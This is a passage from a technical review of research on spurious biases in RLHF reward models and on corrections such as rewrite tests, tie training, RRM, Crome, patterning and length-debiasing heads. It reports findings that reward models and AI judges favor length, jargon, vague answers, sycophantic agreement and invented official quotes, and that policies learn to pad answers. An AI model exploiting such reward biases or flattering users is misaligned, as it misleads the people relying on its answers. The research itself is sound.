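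The researchers tested single and double rewrites on film reviews, measuring the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should not change the score. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6 on the reward model FsfairX. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives the correct effect, zero. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became less accurate as the researchers added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

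To see why the errors cancel, write an answer's score as a + e. Here a depends on the feature under test and on everything the rewriter leaves alone, and e depends on whatever it changes by accident. The two comparisons are

original − rewrite = (a_with + e_original) − (a_without + e_rewritten)

second rewrite − first rewrite = (a_with + e′_rewritten) − (a_without + e_rewritten)

In the first line the e terms differ systematically, because GPT-4o rewrote only one of the texts. In the second line it rewrote both, so the e terms cancel on average. This assumes that the accidental changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the score does not depend on the feature under test.

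The first assumption is doubtful for length. A rewriter may add facts when it lengthens an answer and cut them when it shortens one. The error then changes direction along with the feature, so a second rewrite does not remove it. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, the padded answer about exercise includes advice to do at least 30 minutes a day, which is missing from the short answer.

Reber and colleagues found that length had a much smaller effect on leading reward models when they measured it with two rewrites than when they simply compared averages. They suggest that much of the apparent length bias may come from comparing averages. OffsetBias, the version of FsfairX retrained to remove several biases, had also improved less on length than it seemed to, and may have learned to penalize complexity. These findings don't overturn the 2023 results, which came from other reward models and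 included policies whose answers did get longer.

### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question, rewrite the answer to amplify one feature, and then rewrite the result to tone that feature down. For the resulting pairs, they report *skew*, the share in which the model being tested prefers the version with more of the feature, and *miscalibration*, the share in which its preference differs from that of most human judges.

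Here are five invented pairs for jargon:

| Pair | Score with jargon minus score without | Model prefers | People prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | Jargon | Jargon |
| 2 | +0.3 | Jargon | Jargon |
| 3 | +0.1 | Jargon | Plain |
| 4 | −0.4 | Plain | Jargon |
| 5 | −0.9 | Plain | Plain |

The model and people each prefer jargon in three of the five pairs, so both have a skew of 60%. But they disagree on pairs 3 and 4, so the miscalibration is 40%. A developer should aim to match people's skew, which isn't necessarily 50%, but matching it doesn't guarantee agreement on particular answers. Like the win rates for formatting, skew and miscalibration ignore how much the scores differ.

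### What the reward models preferred

The researchers used 100 questions per feature. For length, structure and jargon, they took single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, which call for specific answers. Three people judged each pair of answers. Crowdworkers did this for four of the features, and the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because that required expertise.

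The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and all had learned from the same Skywork preference data. On average they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, but the features differ a great deal:

- **Length:** the reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, people in 33.7%.
- **Jargon:** the reward models preferred it in 47.5% of pairs, people in 20.9%. Miscalibration was above 50%.
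- **Vagueness:** the reward models preferred the vague version in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people did. Miscalibration was again above 50%.
- **Structure:** the reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but so did people, more or less, and miscalibration was only 12.6%.
- **Sycophancy:** the reward models preferred the agreeing version slightly less often than people did, yet miscalibration was 40.6%.

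Three general language models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) did worse on sycophancy. They chose the agreeing version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it roughly 50% of the time.

The 40.6% for sycophancy is hard to attribute to flaws in the reward models, because the human judges hardly agreed with each other. The paper's agreement measure counts a 3–0 vote as 1 and a 2–1 vote as two-thirds, so three people flipping coins would average 75%, or a little less if they sometimes called a tie. The judges reached 85.7% for vagueness and 80.7% for structure, but only 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. On these last two features, the majority verdict on any one pair is mostly noise, so no reward model could have matched it reliably. People's overall lean toward shorter answers is still informative because it averages many votes.

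The disagreement is more damaging for jargon and vagueness. On jargon, the reward models matched people's choices no better than chance, which would produce disagreement on about 49% of pairs.

The result for vagueness has a different weakness, as the reward models might be responding to layout. In the example the paper prints, the vague answer is a series of labeled points and the specific one is in paragraphs, and the reward models prefer structure nine times out of ten. A second rewrite would not cancel this effect, because the rewriter adds labeled points when it makes an answer vaguer and removes them when it makes one more specific. The researchers who judged these pairs also knew what they were testing.

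### From the training data to the test

To find out where the preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues labeled the features in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

The researchers conclude that reward models amplify such imbalances. For structure, the step from 65.5% to 89.5% does not require amplification. A Bradley-Terry model whose only input was which answer was structured would fit a score gap of 0.64. Differences in content often outweigh a gap of that size in the training pairs, but the content is nearly the same in the test pairs, so a small, steady bonus can decide almost every comparison.

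Jargon is more puzzling, because it won slightly more often than not in training, but the judges of the rewritten pairs mostly rejected it. Perhaps jargon in ordinary answers tends to come with expertise, while rewriting adds only the obscurity. If so, jargon would be a by-product of quality, like length in a thorough answer. The researchers didn't retrain a reward model on balanced data, so the link between the training set and these preferences is plausible but untested.

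The paper also measures how strongly each feature correlates with being preferred. Across the rewritten pairs, the average correlation was +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, so the model tended to favor these features while people slightly disfavored them. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences than of people's, but the opposite signs matter more than the ratio.

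With 100 pairs, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so −0.12 for a single feature would be compatible with zero. Averaging over five features cuts the error to about 0.045, which makes the human average distinguishable from zero and the gap of 0.48 far too large to be chance. But the average combines structure, which people liked, with jargon, which they disliked, so it doesn't describe either. The skews have a margin of about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to establish the differences of about 26 points for length and jargon but too large to detect a change of 3 or 4 points.

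### Adding pairs in which the feature loses

Small changes matter for the paper's correction, which trains the reward models further on new pairs. The researchers found Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature, then used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They left the chosen answer unchanged and still treated it as better. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature, and for structure and jargon they mixed in 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

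Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on the general benchmark RewardBench hardly changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
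| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Miscalibration clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The intervals are probably too wide, since they were calculated as if the scores before and after training were independent samples, although both come from the same pairs. Even so, the data don't show whether miscalibration for length improved.

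If the increases for structure and sycophancy are real, they arise because every new pair has the feature only in the losing answer. Training on these pairs pushes the reward model against the feature, however much people like it. The reward models already matched people on structure and favored agreement less than people did, so this training moved them away from people's preferences. So a developer should compare the model with people before deciding which features to train against. When the researchers combined 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, jargon's skew fell to just over 23%, close to people's 20.9%. Length's fell to 45.2%, still well above people's 33.7%.

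### Searching without a list of suspects

Every test so far starts with a feature that someone suspects. In 2026, Fein and colleagues found that five strong reward models still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. The reward models also favored the styles of particular language models, a bias that researchers could easily overlook when listing features to test.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) searches for features in the preference data itself. The researchers turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's in each pair. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, then learns 32 features that describe these differences, with about four active in any pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a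 feature is strong and describes what the feature seems to represent. A second language model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results don't match its values. A logistic regression then estimates how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of winning when both answers are the same length.

In Chatbot Arena votes, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, and refusals often lost to unsafe answers. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered the win rate by 14 points in the Anthropic data, and mentioning sustainability lowered it by 34 points in Community Alignment. Most Community Alignment annotators place themselves in the political center or on the left, and Movva and colleagues think the annotators rejected the topic because it was irrelevant to the question. But a reward model could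 learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, including relevant ones.

As one check on the features, a regression using them alone ranks a random win above a random loss 67% of the time, compared with 77% for a reward model trained on the same data. In a second check, the annotator's written explanation matched at least one active feature in 60.4% of pairs, while four inactive features picked at random produced a match in 33.3%. The most direct check reversed the labels of the 1,000 Arena pairs with the strongest refusal feature. This raised a reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, without lowering its other scores. The result confirms that the feature affects what the reward model learns, though reversing the labels also overrides the choices of the people who voted.

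The method can't find a feature that never differs between the two answers in a pair. It also doesn't use the prompt, so it can show that people dislike mentions of sustainability but not that they dislike them when they are irrelevant. Movva and colleagues point out that the features are only correlated with people's choices, so it would still take a rewriting experiment to show which of them a reward model responds to.

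Readable features also leave out much of what drives a judgment. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied the same method to three language models acting as judges, and only 18 of the 32 features received a description that held up. Features learned directly from the judges' decisions predicted those decisions far better, ranking wins above losses 81% to 84% of the time instead of 61% to 66%. However, at most six of these features could be described in words.

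In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) look for spurious features in the reward model instead of the preference data. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and proposes features that might explain the high scores. Other models rewrite answers with and without each feature. The search keeps features that raise the reward model's score but that Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, disfavors. It then generates variations on those features and repeats the process.

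The researchers ran this search on Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 3.1 8B, which scores highly on RM-Bench. Of 17 candidate features, 10 passed a final test on new prompts with three different rewriters. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search found it by accident. One sampled answer contained a typo, the language model proposed typos as a feature, and the variations led from misspellings to repeated words to extra spaces. More worryingly, the search suggested that the reward model gives higher scores to answers about events that never happened when they include quotations attributed to officials. The researchers then added invented details to such answers, which raised the score by 2.5 points on average.

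The same experiment shows the effect of formatting better than a single win rate does. Lists had no effect on this reward model's score across a broad mix of prompts, but they added 2.3 points on requests for everyday how-to guides, where a list can help the reader.

This search counts a disagreement between the reward model and Claude as a bias, subject to a manual check. Some of the ten biases it found are debatable, such as advising a distressed believer in a conspiracy theory to see a mental health professional. To find out what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model's scores. The language model could propose the right feature even when the planted effect was weak, but it did best when a fair share of the sampled answers had the feature and a fair share lacked it. If no sampled answer contains a feature, the search can find it only through a lucky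 variation. Some features that never appear are harmless, though, since rewarding triple spaces does no harm if the policy never writes them.

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) adds a suspected feature to wrong answers on questions with known solutions, and counts the feature as a bias if a language model judging the answers then makes more mistakes. This test doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but it counts any increase in mistakes, however small. The weakest judge, which was already wrong almost half the time, had the most "validated" biases, 48.

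In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. An explanation passes if adding the feature it names to the lower-scoring answer raises that answer's score, and removing the feature from the higher-scoring answer lowers that answer's score. Between 38% and 48% of the trained model's explanations passed, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. If the edits moved scores at random, 25% would be expected to pass.

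A search that finds no shortcut is harder to interpret. Ravuru and Srivastava found none in RewardBench 2's instruction-following questions, but they could not tell whether none exists or whether there is one that their coded patterns cannot express.

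## Correcting the training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the answer with the suspected feature always lost, so some of the new pairs trained the reward model to score down lists and agreement that people liked. It is safer to stop the feature from predicting the label, which developers can do by re-pairing answers, rewriting them, or changing how much each pair counts. They can usually keep the ordinary Bradley-Terry or DPO loss. But each method can also discard true signal if an assumption about the new pairs is false.

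### Answers to somebody else's question

Both answers in an ordinary pair respond to the same prompt, so a reward model can often guess the winner without using the prompt at all. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, add pairs that punish this. They shuffle the dataset twice, which matches each prompt with two others at random, and pool the six answers. Three rules label the pairs drawn from this pool:

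- If both answers belong to the prompt, the original label stands.
- If only one answer belongs to the prompt, it wins.
- If neither does, the pair is a tie.

Each original pair gives 14 new ones, eight in which only one answer is on topic and six ties. The short answer about squealing brakes, which originally lost to the padded one, now beats a long, bulleted answer about taxes. Across the eight pairs, the two brake answers win equally often, and their opponents include as many chosen answers as rejected ones. A feature that has nothing to do with the prompt, such as bold type, is therefore about as common among the losers as among the winners. In the equation Σθ = (2/β)μ, these pairs add nothing to the average length difference in μ but add to Σ, so the weight on length shrinks.

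The rules assume that a rejected answer is an acceptable reply to its own prompt, because a language model wrote it for that prompt. They can mislabel refusals. "I can't help with that" suits one dangerous request as well as another, but the rules rank a refusal borrowed from a different prompt below a harmful answer. The method also can't correct features that depend on the prompt. An answer that praises the cyclist's plan to oil her rims is on topic, so ranking it above an answer about taxes doesn't teach the reward model to stop rewarding flattery.

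Most of the new pairs are too easy to teach a reward model much. The researchers started with 700,000 original pairs. They ran an ordinary reward model on half of the new pairs and kept those on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, which left 2.4 million pairs in total. Chosen answers were longer in about 60% of the original pairs, but in the final set they were shorter on average than the rejected ones. The filter probably contributed to this, because an ordinary model tends to make errors when the chosen answer is short.

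With these data, a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B improved from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench. Its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on the benchmark's harder chat pairs but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. The researchers then trained two DPO policies, one on answers labeled by the original reward model and one on answers labeled by the improved model. The second policy had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for the first, and its answers averaged 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. Without the adjustment for length, the win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%.

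The ties contributed little, since the length-controlled win rate was still 51.7% without them. Most of the benefit came from the pairs in which the losing response was off topic, a method Singhal and colleagues had tried in 2023 with less consistent results.

### Better and worse versions of one answer

RRM's pairs teach a reward model what to ignore, but relevance is all they add about what makes an answer good. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that is meant to teach both. A language model lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as accuracy, and then rewrites answers one attribute at a time, improving weaker answers and damaging stronger ones. Each training pair contains an original and its rewrite, with the better version labeled as preferred.

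Such rewrites nearly always change something else too. Adding the sanding tip to the short brake answer also makes it longer, so training on the new pair rewards length as well as the tip. Crome shows the same two answers again under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If the question is about taxes, the tip is irrelevant, but the answer containing it is still longer. A reward model that adds up separate contributions can fit both pairs only by crediting the tip, and this works even if nobody knew in advance that length was the side effect.

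For tied pairs, Crome averages the Bradley-Terry loss over the two possible labels, which is equivalent to including each pair in both orders at half weight.

True signal survives if the language model lists the right attributes and its rewrites change them as intended. The method also assumes, as RRM does, that what the reward model learns from off-topic answers carries over to on-topic ones. A flexible network could instead learn to treat all off-topic answers alike and keep rewarding length in on-topic ones.

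The researchers trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Gemma 2 9B on UltraFeedback and used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriter. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench.

| | Average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Crome's largest advantage is on safety, but it does worse than RRM on the tricky chat pairs. RRM's loss on reasoning did not recur with these data.

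Some of Crome's advantage may come from the rewriter's knowledge, since a rewrite that introduces a factual error also teaches the reward model a fact. The researchers repeated the experiment with a weaker rewriter, Gemma 3 27B, using reward models that read both answers at once. Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. Crome still led on reWordBench, which alters test items without changing their meaning, scoring 67.9% against 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for ordinary training.

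Ties mattered more here than in RRM. Srivastava and colleagues tried several kinds, and every version of Crome with ties was more robust than the version without them. Ties between answers placed under an unrelated question worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the losing answer until its content matched the winner's. Plain paraphrases are riskier because they can change the content by accident.

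### Trimming the longer answer

Kim and colleagues targeted only length and edited it directly. They sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, out of a public collection of 699,000, and had GPT-4o mini write variants of the answers. Some variants changed only the length, through filler, repetition or cuts. Others had worse content at the same length, for instance because details were removed or replaced with wrong ones. A small classifier checked whether the meaning had stayed the same.

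The researchers identified biased pairs using a reward model's scores instead of the original labels. Suppose the model scores the long brake answer higher than the short one, but the order reverses when the long answer is trimmed to the same length. The researchers call this a *preference flip*, and they count a pair as biased if more than half of its variants cause one. By this test, 47% of the pairs were biased. For these pairs, they labeled the short answer as better than the trimmed one. They also added pairs in which an answer beats a worse version of the same length, which brought the total to about 412,000 training pairs.

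The method assumes that once two answers have the same length, the reward model's preference reflects their content. But if the preference flips when the lengths are matched, that shows only that it depended on length. If the trimmed brake answer still has the sanding tip, it is the better answer, and the corrected label is wrong. The corrected labels are therefore only as accurate as the preferences of a reward model that the test has just found to be biased.

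The results suggest this judgment was poor. On Arena votes in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, the corrected reward model's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, which is no better than guessing. On RewardBench's chat pairs, it fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. Average accuracy on that benchmark was close to 50% before and after the correction. The correction removed the preference for length, but the model, which has only 3 billion parameters, had learned little else. Balancing the WebGPT pairs by length had a similar effect in 2023.

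The policy trained on the corrected reward model nevertheless improved. Its win rate against Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, although its answers were little more than half as long. With length control, the win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. The corrected reward model performs at about chance on the tests above, so it probably taught the policy little about content. The policy may have improved mainly because it didn't learn to pad its answers.

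### Ties with random labels

Moya and colleagues propose a correction called *tie training*, which adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features and labels one answer in each pair as chosen at random.

Assigning random labels to ties penalizes any difference between the two answers' scores. Suppose the reward model scores the longer answer in a tie one point higher. If the random label favors that answer, the loss is 0.31, and if not, it is 1.31, for an average of 0.81. With equal scores, the loss is 0.69 either way, so training closes the gap. Since the answers are equally good, the weight on quality has no effect on the gap, and training can close it only by changing the weights on spurious features.

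The equation Σθ = (2/β)μ shows the same effect. Each answer in a tie wins half the time, so ties add nothing to μ. The difference in quality is zero, so ties increase only the entry of Σ for the squared difference in length. Σ also determines the *curvature* of the loss, which is how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. Ties make the loss rise more steeply when the length weight moves, but not when the quality weight does. This is what Moya and colleagues mean by adding curvature only in spurious directions.

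Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture, λ₀ the average squared length difference in those pairs, and σ² the average squared length difference in the ties. Then

new length weight / old length weight ≤ αλ₀ / (αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²)

In the earlier example, annotators who liked length produced weights of 0.52 on quality and 0.19 on length. Suppose 30% of the training pairs are ties and their average squared length difference is 5, compared with 1 in the ordinary pairs. The bound is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 5) = 0.32, so at most about a third of the length weight remains. Solving the full equation gives a length weight of 0.05, which is 28% of the original. The quality weight rises to 0.58 because some wins previously attributed to length are now attributed to quality.

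The formula applies when score gaps are small, and it needs a technical condition on how the features vary together. In a simulation with linear models and the same ratio of 5, the measured reduction followed the formula.

Training on ties preserves the true signal if the two answers in each tie are equally good. A long answer with the sanding tip and a short one without it are not equally good, so that pair is not labeled a tie, and the model can still learn to value thoroughness from the ordinary pairs.

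### The hotel experiment with ties

In the hotel task, ordinary DPO left a small model relying on irrelevant details. The researchers made ties, which are pairs of hotels with almost equal utility. They gave one hotel in each pair, chosen at random, the most impressive irrelevant details, such as a large lobby and a new building, and gave the other the least impressive. For comparison, they also made ties in which these details followed utility, so the two hotels differed little. Ties made up 30% of the training data in both cases.

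| Test pairs | Ordinary DPO | With strong-contrast ties | With weak-contrast ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details follow utility, as in training | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| Details unrelated to utility | 74% | 83% | 82% |
| Details run against utility | 64% | 87% | 77% |

Strong-contrast ties removed most of the damage from reversed correlations without hurting performance on ordinary pairs. The extra data can't explain all of this improvement, since the same number of weak-contrast ties helped less. In a separate series of runs, making ties 10% of the data raised accuracy under reversed correlations by 11.4 points, about half of the gain from making them 50%. It remains unclear why the model did better when the irrelevant details were negatively correlated with utility than when they were unrelated to it, since weaker reliance on those details doesn't explain the difference.

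The experiment is also an easy case because the researchers wrote the formula for utility, so they knew which hotels were nearly equal and which details were irrelevant.

### Choosing ties by their margin

Some ties correct a model more than others. If the model already gives two answers the same score, training on that tie changes nothing. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, calculate how strongly a tie pulls on the spurious weights. With *m* the score gap and *d* the difference in spurious features, the pull is

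(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d

A larger gap increases the pull and suggests that the answers differ in the features the model relies on most. If those differences follow a normal distribution shaped like the one in the ordinary pairs, the expected correction from a tie with gap m is proportional to m · tanh(m/2). A tie with a gap of 2 would provide about as much correction as twelve ties with a gap of 0.5.

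The resulting procedure is to train on the ordinary pairs, score a pool of candidate ties, keep those with the largest gaps, and retrain from the original starting point. The researchers tested it with a small Llama model on a version of the hotel task and on a task in which the better answer usually has more emojis. The table gives accuracy after adding 500 ties, measured with the correlation reversed.

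| | Random choice of ties | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 well-chosen ties did better than 750 random ones. A more compute-intensive rule, which uses gradients to estimate each tie's effect, did about as well on hotels and worse on emojis.

The researchers made these ties themselves by changing only the spurious details of an answer, so they could assume that the pairs in the pool were true ties. With real answers, a large gap may come from the model rewarding a spurious feature, or from a real difference in quality that the person who declared the tie missed. Choosing the pairs with the largest gaps would collect both kinds, and training on the second kind would remove some of what the model had correctly learned about quality.

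### Who decides that two answers are equal

With tie training, annotators don't have to say which answer is better, but someone still has to judge that neither is. If people can't ignore length when they compare two answers, it is unclear why we should trust them to recognize a tie.

Moya and colleagues accept that true quality is hidden and that developers have to estimate it from noisy feedback or imperfect reward models, but they argue that tied options don't have to be exactly equal in quality. Ties reduce spurious weights as long as the differences in quality are small compared with the differences in spurious features, and the hotels in their experiment were only nearly equal. They say that how much error the method tolerates is an open problem.

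This reply works better for random mistakes than for mistakes that annotators share. Suppose annotators like length and call two answers equal when the longer one is worse by 0.2 units of quality for every extra unit of length. The reward model gives such a pair equal scores when its length weight is a fifth of its quality weight, so training on these ties pushes the length weight toward that fraction, which reflects the annotators' taste, instead of toward zero. In the worked example, the length weight would not fall below about 0.11 however many of these ties were added.

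More careful judges can improve on this. If people who check facts and take their time decide which pairs are ties, training reduces the weight on features that misled the hurried annotators but not the careful ones. A feature that misleads both groups keeps some of its weight.

Candidates for ties should be easy to find, because developers often discard them. The dataset behind RRM omits pairs with similar scores, and Anthropic's researchers dropped the weakest preferences from their data. If developers know which feature they suspect, they can also edit it directly, as with the hotel details. For unknown features, Moya and colleagues suggest pairing answers from different prompts, which is how RRM makes its ties.

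### Patterning

A developer can also keep the existing pairs and change how much each one counts. Wang and colleagues do this with *patterning*, which estimates the effect of every training pair on a chosen test. They applied it to the Gemma 2 9B baseline that did worse than chance on RM-Bench Hard, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Its training set contains 74,508 pairs. The procedure has five steps:

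1. Choose the quantities to change. The researchers used the reward model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons.
2. Produce many slightly different versions of the trained model by letting its weights drift at random while keeping the loss on the training data low.
3. For each training pair, check how its loss varies across these versions. If versions with a lower loss on the pair also tend to have a lower loss on Hard, then giving the pair more weight should improve Hard. The strength of this link is the pair's *susceptibility*.
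4. Set a target, and solve for the smallest changes in the pairs' weights that should reach it. The main target was to raise the loss on Easy, lower the loss on Hard by the same amount, and lower the loss on Normal by half as much.
5. Retrain with the new weights. If a pair's weight comes out negative, swap its chosen and rejected answers.

A higher loss on Easy is a reasonable aim. Style points to the correct answer there, so a model that relies on style less will get some of those comparisons wrong.

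The researchers also tried a target with fifteen parts, one for each of the three difficulty levels in chat, code, math, requests a model should refuse and requests it should answer.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs count equally | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Three-part target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen-part target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

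The three-part target raised accuracy on Hard by 14.2 points and lowered it on Easy by 14.0, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The reward model's mistakes depended less on style, but it did not get better at recognizing correct answers. In chat, accuracy was almost equal on Easy (65.5%) and Hard (65.9%), but both were well below the 74.3% on Normal, where the styles match. Style apparently still affected the scores, sometimes in favor of the elaborate answer and sometimes against it.

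These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers took the target from RM-Bench and also tested on it. RewardBench 2 is only a partly independent check, because they consulted it when choosing the target and the strength of the reweighting.

### The refusals that lost their weight

The three-part target lowered accuracy most on requests that a model should answer but might wrongly refuse. Accuracy on the Easy comparisons for these requests fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The correct response is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal, which is usually shorter, so a correction aimed at length was likely to reduce accuracy here.

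Because patterning gives each training pair a weight, the researchers could look for the cause. They found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was at least twice as long. Their average weight was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. The weight was negative in 27% of them, so retraining taught the model to prefer the refusal in those pairs.

Retraining with the weights of these pairs set back to 1 reduced the fall on Easy from 44.1 points to 13.3 and slightly increased the overall gain on Hard, to 14.6 points. In these pairs the chosen answer was longer because it answered the question, and the earlier reweighting had removed this true signal along with the bias.

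The fifteen-part target avoided the problem without manual repair. Accuracy on the same Easy comparisons fell by only 1.7 points. But this target swapped the labels of 18% of all pairs, compared with 5% for the three-part target, and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. It also gave low weights to one source of apparently sound data, in which a trained assistant wrote the chosen answers and an untuned model wrote the rejected ones. These pairs mostly improved performance at all levels of difficulty, but they helped Easy the most, and the target penalized that imbalance.

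Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's B200 chips. SteerRM, a correction applied inside a finished reward model, has gained up to 13.2 points on Hard without retraining. Some of patterning's computation doesn't have to be repeated for each model, since the weights computed for Gemma 2 9B also raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 13.6 points for the 27-billion-parameter one. They raised it by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture.

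### Better labels instead of new weights

Skywork-Reward-V2 corrected the training pairs by using human checks and AI judges to select 26 million from a pool of 40 million. It also trained Llama 3.1 8B, so its result can be compared with the two that Wang and colleagues report for that model.

| Training data for Llama 3.1 8B | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74,508 pairs | 86.2% | 71.5% | 46.6% |
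| The same pairs with patterning weights from Gemma | 84.2% | 71.2% | 49.4% |
| 26 million selected pairs | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

Curation raised accuracy on Hard by 40 points and on Easy by 11. It differs from patterning in its effect on Normal, where style gives no help and patterning left accuracy almost unchanged. A reward model that ignores style completely can't be expected to do much better on Hard than on Normal, and it can raise that limit only by identifying correct answers more accurately.

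The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the curated set is also about 350 times larger. The version trained on 40 million pairs scored even higher on Hard, so discarding pairs wasn't essential. Better labels and more pairs are more likely explanations for the improvement, but few developers can afford both.

Curation also removes only the errors that its judges notice. The automated search for reward-model biases found several in this same curated model.

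## Correcting the reward model itself

A developer who can't improve the preference pairs can still change how a reward model turns an answer into a score. Some corrections add a term to the training loss, while others adjust a finished model's scores or edit its activations. Many correct only for length, which is easy to measure.

### A separate head for length

A reward model is usually a language model with a *head* on top. The head takes the network's last hidden state, a long list of numbers, and turns it into a score by computing a weighted sum. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the network two heads that read the same hidden state, one for quality and one for length. During training, the Bradley-Terry loss applies to the sum of their scores, r_Q + r_L, so the two heads have to explain people's choices together. An extra term in the loss divides the work between them:

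|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)

This term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score's correlation with length is 0 and the length score's is 1. Another term pushes the two heads' weights to be orthogonal. After training, the developer discards the length head and trains the policy on r_Q alone.

The researchers trained the model on 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. GPT-4 then compared the policies' answers with the starting model's. At equal length, policies trained on r_Q did better than those trained on an ordinary reward, even though the latter had length penalties and more tuning. Eight college students who judged answers of similar average length also preferred the r_Q policies.

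But the corrected model still favored longer answers more than people did, which the correlation does not show. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The model agreed with them on 82.4% of those pairs, and on 45.4% of the pairs in which they chose the shorter answer. These figures imply that it picked the longer answer in about 73% of all pairs, down from 78% without the correction.

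One possible reason is that the extra term measures the correlation across the chosen answers in a batch and, separately, across the rejected ones, so it never compares two answers to the same prompt. Bradley-Terry training lets all the scores for a prompt shift up or down together. The model could therefore reach zero correlation by scoring every answer lower on prompts that draw long answers, without changing its preference between two answers to the same prompt.

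Zero correlation is also the wrong target if longer answers really are better. Suppose quality and length each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.4. If a reward model measured quality perfectly, its scores would also have a correlation of 0.4 with length. It could bring that to zero by scoring quality minus 0.4 times length, but then a useful step that adds one unit of quality and one of length would earn 0.6 points instead of 1, and the shorter of two equally good answers would score higher.

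### Subtracting a fitted curve

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores afterwards. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on the answer's length. To estimate the bias, they collect many scored answers and fit a smooth curve of score against length, using a regression that gives most weight to answers of nearby length. The corrected margin between two answers is

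(score of A − score of B) − (curve at A's length − curve at B's length)

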